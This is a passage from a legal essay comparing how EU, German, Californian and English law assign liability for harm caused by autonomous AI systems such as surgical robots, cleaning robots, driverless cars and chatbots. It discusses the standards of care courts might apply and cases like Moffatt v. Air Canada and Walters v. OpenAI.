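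For a hospital, a no-fault scheme may differ little in practice from the helper model. Suppose a surgeon and a robot operate together and nobody can tell whose mistake injured the patient. If both count as helpers under § 278, the hospital is liable either way. The patient must still show that at least one of them performed badly, which a no-fault scheme would not require.

### What European lawmakers chose

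The European Parliament came closest to the Expert Group's approach, though it did not adopt finding 18. In a resolution of 20 October 2020, it asked the Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a draft. Under this draft, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain immaterial harm.

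Operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault, for instance by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed its updates. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. This second rule closely resembles § 831, although Parliament arrived at it without treating the machine as a helper. It also has the weakness that Wagner identified, since the careful hospital in Illustration 12 would pay nothing unless the law classed surgical robots as high-risk.

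In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which did not use the helper model and left national rules on auxiliaries unchanged. It covered claims that required the victim to establish somebody's fault. If the victim did so and met certain other conditions, the court would presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output. Courts could also order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Neither measure would help a patient whose hospital had done nothing wrong. The Commission left the question of strict liability for operators to a later review.

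That review never took place. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

That leaves Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new law on defective products, which also bypasses the helper model by placing liability mainly on manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive treats software as a product and removes the €500 threshold for property damage, under which the owner of the €500 vase would have recovered nothing from the robot's manufacturer.

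Two changes matter particularly for autonomous systems. First, a court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It may also have to presume one if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Second, manufacturers are liable for defects that arise after the sale from things they still control, such as updates. The patient in Illustration 3, whose robot had no defect when it left the factory, may therefore have a claim that the old directive excluded.

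But the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. A manufacturer would try this defence in a case like the one the experts described, where nobody could have foreseen the malfunction.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property or data used only for professional purposes, purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. A client who loses savings because an investment program gave bad advice must therefore rely on other law. German tort law generally does not protect purely financial interests against negligence, so extending § 831 would seldom help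 the client. A contract with the adviser would help if the court treated the program as a helper under § 278. The contractual analogy is therefore most useful in cases that the directive does not cover.

### California and England

California's Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called her bill a "simple but powerful guardrail". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and blocks an argument that some AI developers had tried to use.

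Like the helper model, the law prevents a company from avoiding liability by blaming the machine that did its work, but it does not attribute the machine's conduct to the company. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill alongside the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. A patient who sued a hospital for negligence would still have to prove that the hospital had been careless, and an unforeseeable malfunction would remain a valid defense.

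In England, the main document is a non-binding legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It expects existing contract and tort law to resolve most disputes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

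Existing English law has no obvious place for a machine as helper. An employer is vicariously liable for a tort that someone else has committed, and an AI system cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. This familiar objection about legal capacity has more force against the English doctrine than against § 278, because the English doctrine depends on the other person's own liability. The employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

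The final statement added a discussion of non-delegable duties as another route to liability, which Mills & Reeve count among its most important changes. An organisation with such a duty must ensure that care is taken and remains responsible even if it hands the task to someone else. Healthcare bodies may remain liable for AI-related harm on this basis. This liability is not vicarious, but its effect is close to that of § 278, since in both cases the hospital is responsible for the performance of its own obligation.

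The Taskforce also links autonomy to the liability of developers. Its consultation draft defined AI partly by the user's limited ability to control its output, as CMS explained in *UKJT consultation*. Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, report the conclusion that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Developers of general-purpose models, however, will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen, as Legal IT Insider noted in *AI liability clarified*.

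A claim for breach of a non-delegable duty might therefore be the best option for an English patient injured by a robot that nobody could have expected to fail. But the hospital would not be liable for every bad result. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for a brain injury that a pupil suffered during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, but only if the people entrusted with the lesson had been negligent. A court that applied this condition to a robot would have to decide what negligence by a machine could mean.

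## How a machine's performance should be judged

The same problem arises outside England, because in many countries a principal is liable only if the auxiliary misbehaved. When a surgeon harms a patient, a court can ask whether a careful colleague would have made the same cut. A robot cannot be careless in the ordinary sense, and a bad result alone proves little, since careful surgeons also harm patients. If every bad result counted against the robot, the hospital would be liable for harm that it would not have to answer for if a surgeon had caused it. The court therefore needs a standard for judging the robot's performance.

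### Finding 19 and the surgical robot

The Commission's Expert Group discussed this question in some depth but reached no final conclusion. Finding 19 contains the answer its members found most convincing. The benchmark is "primarily the one accepted for human auxiliaries". Once autonomous technology is better than human auxiliaries at preventing harm, the benchmark becomes the performance of comparable technology on the market that the operator could be expected to use, given its duty to choose a suitable system.

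Illustration 13 applies this to the surgical robot. To use invented figures, suppose a human surgeon would have made a 5 cm cut and the best robots a 3 cm cut. If the hospital's robot cuts 10 cm, the experts think misconduct is easy to establish. If it cuts 4 cm, it has done better than a surgeon but worse than the best robots, and the court must decide whether the hospital should have bought a better one. The experts would treat this like any other complaint about a hospital's resources, such as an outdated X-ray machine or too few doctors.

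In the 4 cm case, the court is judging the hospital's purchase, which finding 16 already covers. If the hospital had good reasons for choosing its model, it pays nothing. Vicarious liability makes a difference only if the robot did worse than its own model normally does. For example, a robot whose model usually cuts 3 cm might cut 4 cm because of an unforeseeable malfunction, as in Illustration 12. The hospital chose well, but the robot still fell short of the benchmark. The experts do not specify whether a court should look at the single operation or the model's usual record, and in this example the outcome depends on which one it uses.

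Finding 19 can also favour the robot's patient over the surgeon's. The robot's patient might have a claim for a 4 cm cut, while the surgeon's patient would have none for a 5 cm cut. The hospital would then have a reason to keep its surgeon instead of buying a good robot that is not the best. Ryan Abbott, whose 2018 article the experts cite on this point, argues that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge people against them too. That would restore equal treatment, but courts would then find ordinary surgeons negligent.

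### The careful human and the foil wall

Hacker considers three possible answers for § 278 BGB. The simplest is to drop the fault requirement, so that a cleaning firm pays for whatever its robot breaks. He rejects this because § 278 expressly requires fault, and only the legislature can remove that requirement.

He prefers the comparison with a careful human, under which the firm pays for the vase. He contrasts this with a flat that has a "wall" of thin foil that looks exactly like plastered stone. The robot brushes against it in a way that would not harm stone, and the foil tears. If a careful person would typically not have noticed the foil either, the firm does not pay.

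Under this test, a firm cannot defend itself by showing that its robot performs well on average. A robot may break fewer vases a year than human cleaners do, but the owner of a broken vase needs compensation just as much. The firm still benefits from a safer robot, because fewer accidents mean less compensation to pay. The test also fits how German courts already apply § 278 to human helpers. If it is unclear what a careful person would have noticed, German contract law favours the customer, because a party that breaches a contract must prove that it was not responsible.

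The foil wall also shows a weakness in Hacker's test. A robot with better sensors might recognise the foil, but buying one would not reduce the firm's liability, because the firm is not liable in this case anyway. Hacker concedes that his test encourages firms to use robots that imitate careful people without surpassing them. He expects other incentives to partly make up for this, since firms want to avoid disputes and customers will prefer robots that do not damage their property, especially where they could not recover the loss.

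His third option is to compare the robot with technical standards for AI. The firm would be liable only if the whole class of robot fell short of the standards that applied when it was put on the market or later updated. This would allow for machines that make some strange errors but cause less harm overall. In 2018, however, Hacker found no suitable standards. The American guidelines for automated vehicles were voluntary and did not cover how developers should train a model, and the international standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, was not designed for machine learning.

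That objection weakened in 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. His other objection still holds. Standards for training a model are addressed mainly to manufacturers, so he thinks they belong in product liability law. A cleaning firm that did not train its robot can do little to make it comply with them.

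### The care promised in the contract

Lohmann and Preßler would drop the comparison with an imaginary human and measure the machine's work directly against the care promised in the contract. They cite a German textbook's remark that it is hard to picture a debtor in the role of a motor vehicle or an alarm clock.

The results are often the same as Hacker's. In their example, based on a decision of the Karlsruhe Court of Appeal, a care robot leaves a resident alone. The robot has to meet the standard for an average human carer. The human standard also works if the robot is better than a carer, although courts would then have to decide whether to require that better performance.

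Comparing a machine with a human fails when the machine does something no person does, or does a human task in a completely different way. For instance, no carer could track the gait of every resident at once and predict who is about to fall. Lohmann and Preßler accept that courts would then need a "digital" standard of care. They do not think the variety of AI systems makes such a standard impossible, because human helpers also differ in how they respond to the same problem.

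A contract can sometimes set the standard. If a hospital advertises 3 cm cuts and charges extra for them, the patient can argue that it promised that precision, regardless of what a human surgeon would have achieved. This argument isn't available to someone who has no contract, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

### Comparison with other machines

In a 2017 article on product liability, which Hacker cites, Gerhard Wagner argues for a standard based on comparable systems. Machines make different mistakes from people. A driverless car does not fall asleep, but it may misread an object that any driver would recognise. If courts compare each accident with what a human would have done, companies pay for errors a human would not have made and get no credit for the accidents their machines prevented. They also have little reason to improve on human performance, as the foil wall example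 shows.

A court that used the best system as its standard would find every other system inadequate. Wagner would therefore limit damages to the harm in excess of what comparable systems cause. Suppose that, over a million kilometres, comparable delivery robots cause €100,000 of harm and a retailer's robots cause €130,000. The retailer would pay €30,000. Without the limit, the retailer would pay nothing if its robots caused €100,000 of harm, but the full €101,000 if they caused €101,000. The limit removes this jump, so in the second case the retailer would pay only €1,000.

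This gives companies sensible incentives but creates a problem for victims, because usually nobody can tell which accidents belong to the excess. If a court divided the €30,000 in proportion to everyone's losses, each victim would recover about 23%, so a pedestrian with a €10,000 loss would receive about €2,300. That is hard to reconcile with functional equivalence, because a pedestrian hit by a careless human courier might recover the full loss.

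The standard also requires evidence about other companies' machines. The experts propose that producers build in logging where appropriate and proportionate, and that courts presume the missing facts against an operator who withholds the data. In their example, two driverless cars would normally exchange signals about which enters a lane first. If the owner of one car refuses to disclose its data after a crash, the court presumes that it signalled the other car to go first and then went itself. But a log records only what that car did. To compare it with other systems, an injured person would need a rule like finding 27, which shifts the burden of proving fault if establishing the standard of care is disproportionately difficult or expensive.

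### What the choice means for driverless cars

Driving is one field with data on both people and machines. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the areas where the taxis operate. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, counting crashes regardless of who was to blame. The study was peer-reviewed, and the researchers worked for Waymo.

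Over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100 crashes that injured pedestrians, then, the taxis would have had about 8. Imagine a second taxi company whose driverless cars would have had 30. If the first company's cars serve as the yardstick and every crash causes the same harm, the standards lead to different results:

| Standard | Company with 8 crashes | Company with 30 crashes |
|---|---|---|
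| Average human record | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Hacker's careful human | Pays for each crash that a careful driver would have avoided | Pays for each crash that a careful driver would have avoided |
| Comparable systems with Wagner's limit | Pays nothing | Pays for the harm of 22 crashes |
| Finding 19 | Pays only if a car did worse than its model normally does | Also pays if it could be expected to use the safer cars |

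The last entry depends on whether the safer cars are for sale. If their maker runs them only in its own fleet, the second company could hardly be expected to use them. The first row also makes both companies look better than it should, because the average human record includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The law requires drivers to be careful, and the gap between the taxis and a careful driver is probably smaller than 92%.

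Waymo's cars have also made the kind of mistake that Hacker and Wagner disagree about. In May 2024 the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into incidents that included collisions with gates and chains. It noted that some cars had hit clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles. Under Hacker's test, the company would pay for a broken gate just as the cleaning firm pays for the vase, no matter how few pedestrians its cars injure.

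### What courts have judged

Several court rulings on AI output concern false statements, which are easier to judge than a surgical cut because a court can compare them with the facts. The court must still decide whether a false statement alone makes the company liable or whether the company must also have been careless.

In a case decided by the Landgericht Kiel, a German regional court, on 29 February 2024 (6 O 151/23), a business information portal used software to process notices from public registers automatically. The software linked a notice to the wrong company, and the portal reported that this company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The portal argued that no human had been involved. The court treated the software's output as the portal's own and held the portal directly responsible, because it had deliberately used the software to publish such information. It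 ordered the portal to stop. German law does not require fault for an order of this kind, so the court did not have to set a standard of care for software.

The Landgericht Hamburg took a similar approach in September 2025, when it issued an interim injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact. In 2013 the BGH had been more cautious, holding that Google's automatic search suggestions were Google's own content but that Google was generally liable only once it knew that a suggestion violated someone's rights.

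The company's care matters more in claims for damages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

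The tribunal still based liability on negligence. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. But the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the main evidence of carelessness was the wrong answer itself, which contradicted the correct policy elsewhere on the website. The tribunal did not compare the chatbot with a human employee or with other chatbots.

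A court in the US state of Georgia examined the company's care more closely in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. It also found no evidence of negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Walters therefore needed evidence about how developers build such systems, whereas Moffatt had needed little more than a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.
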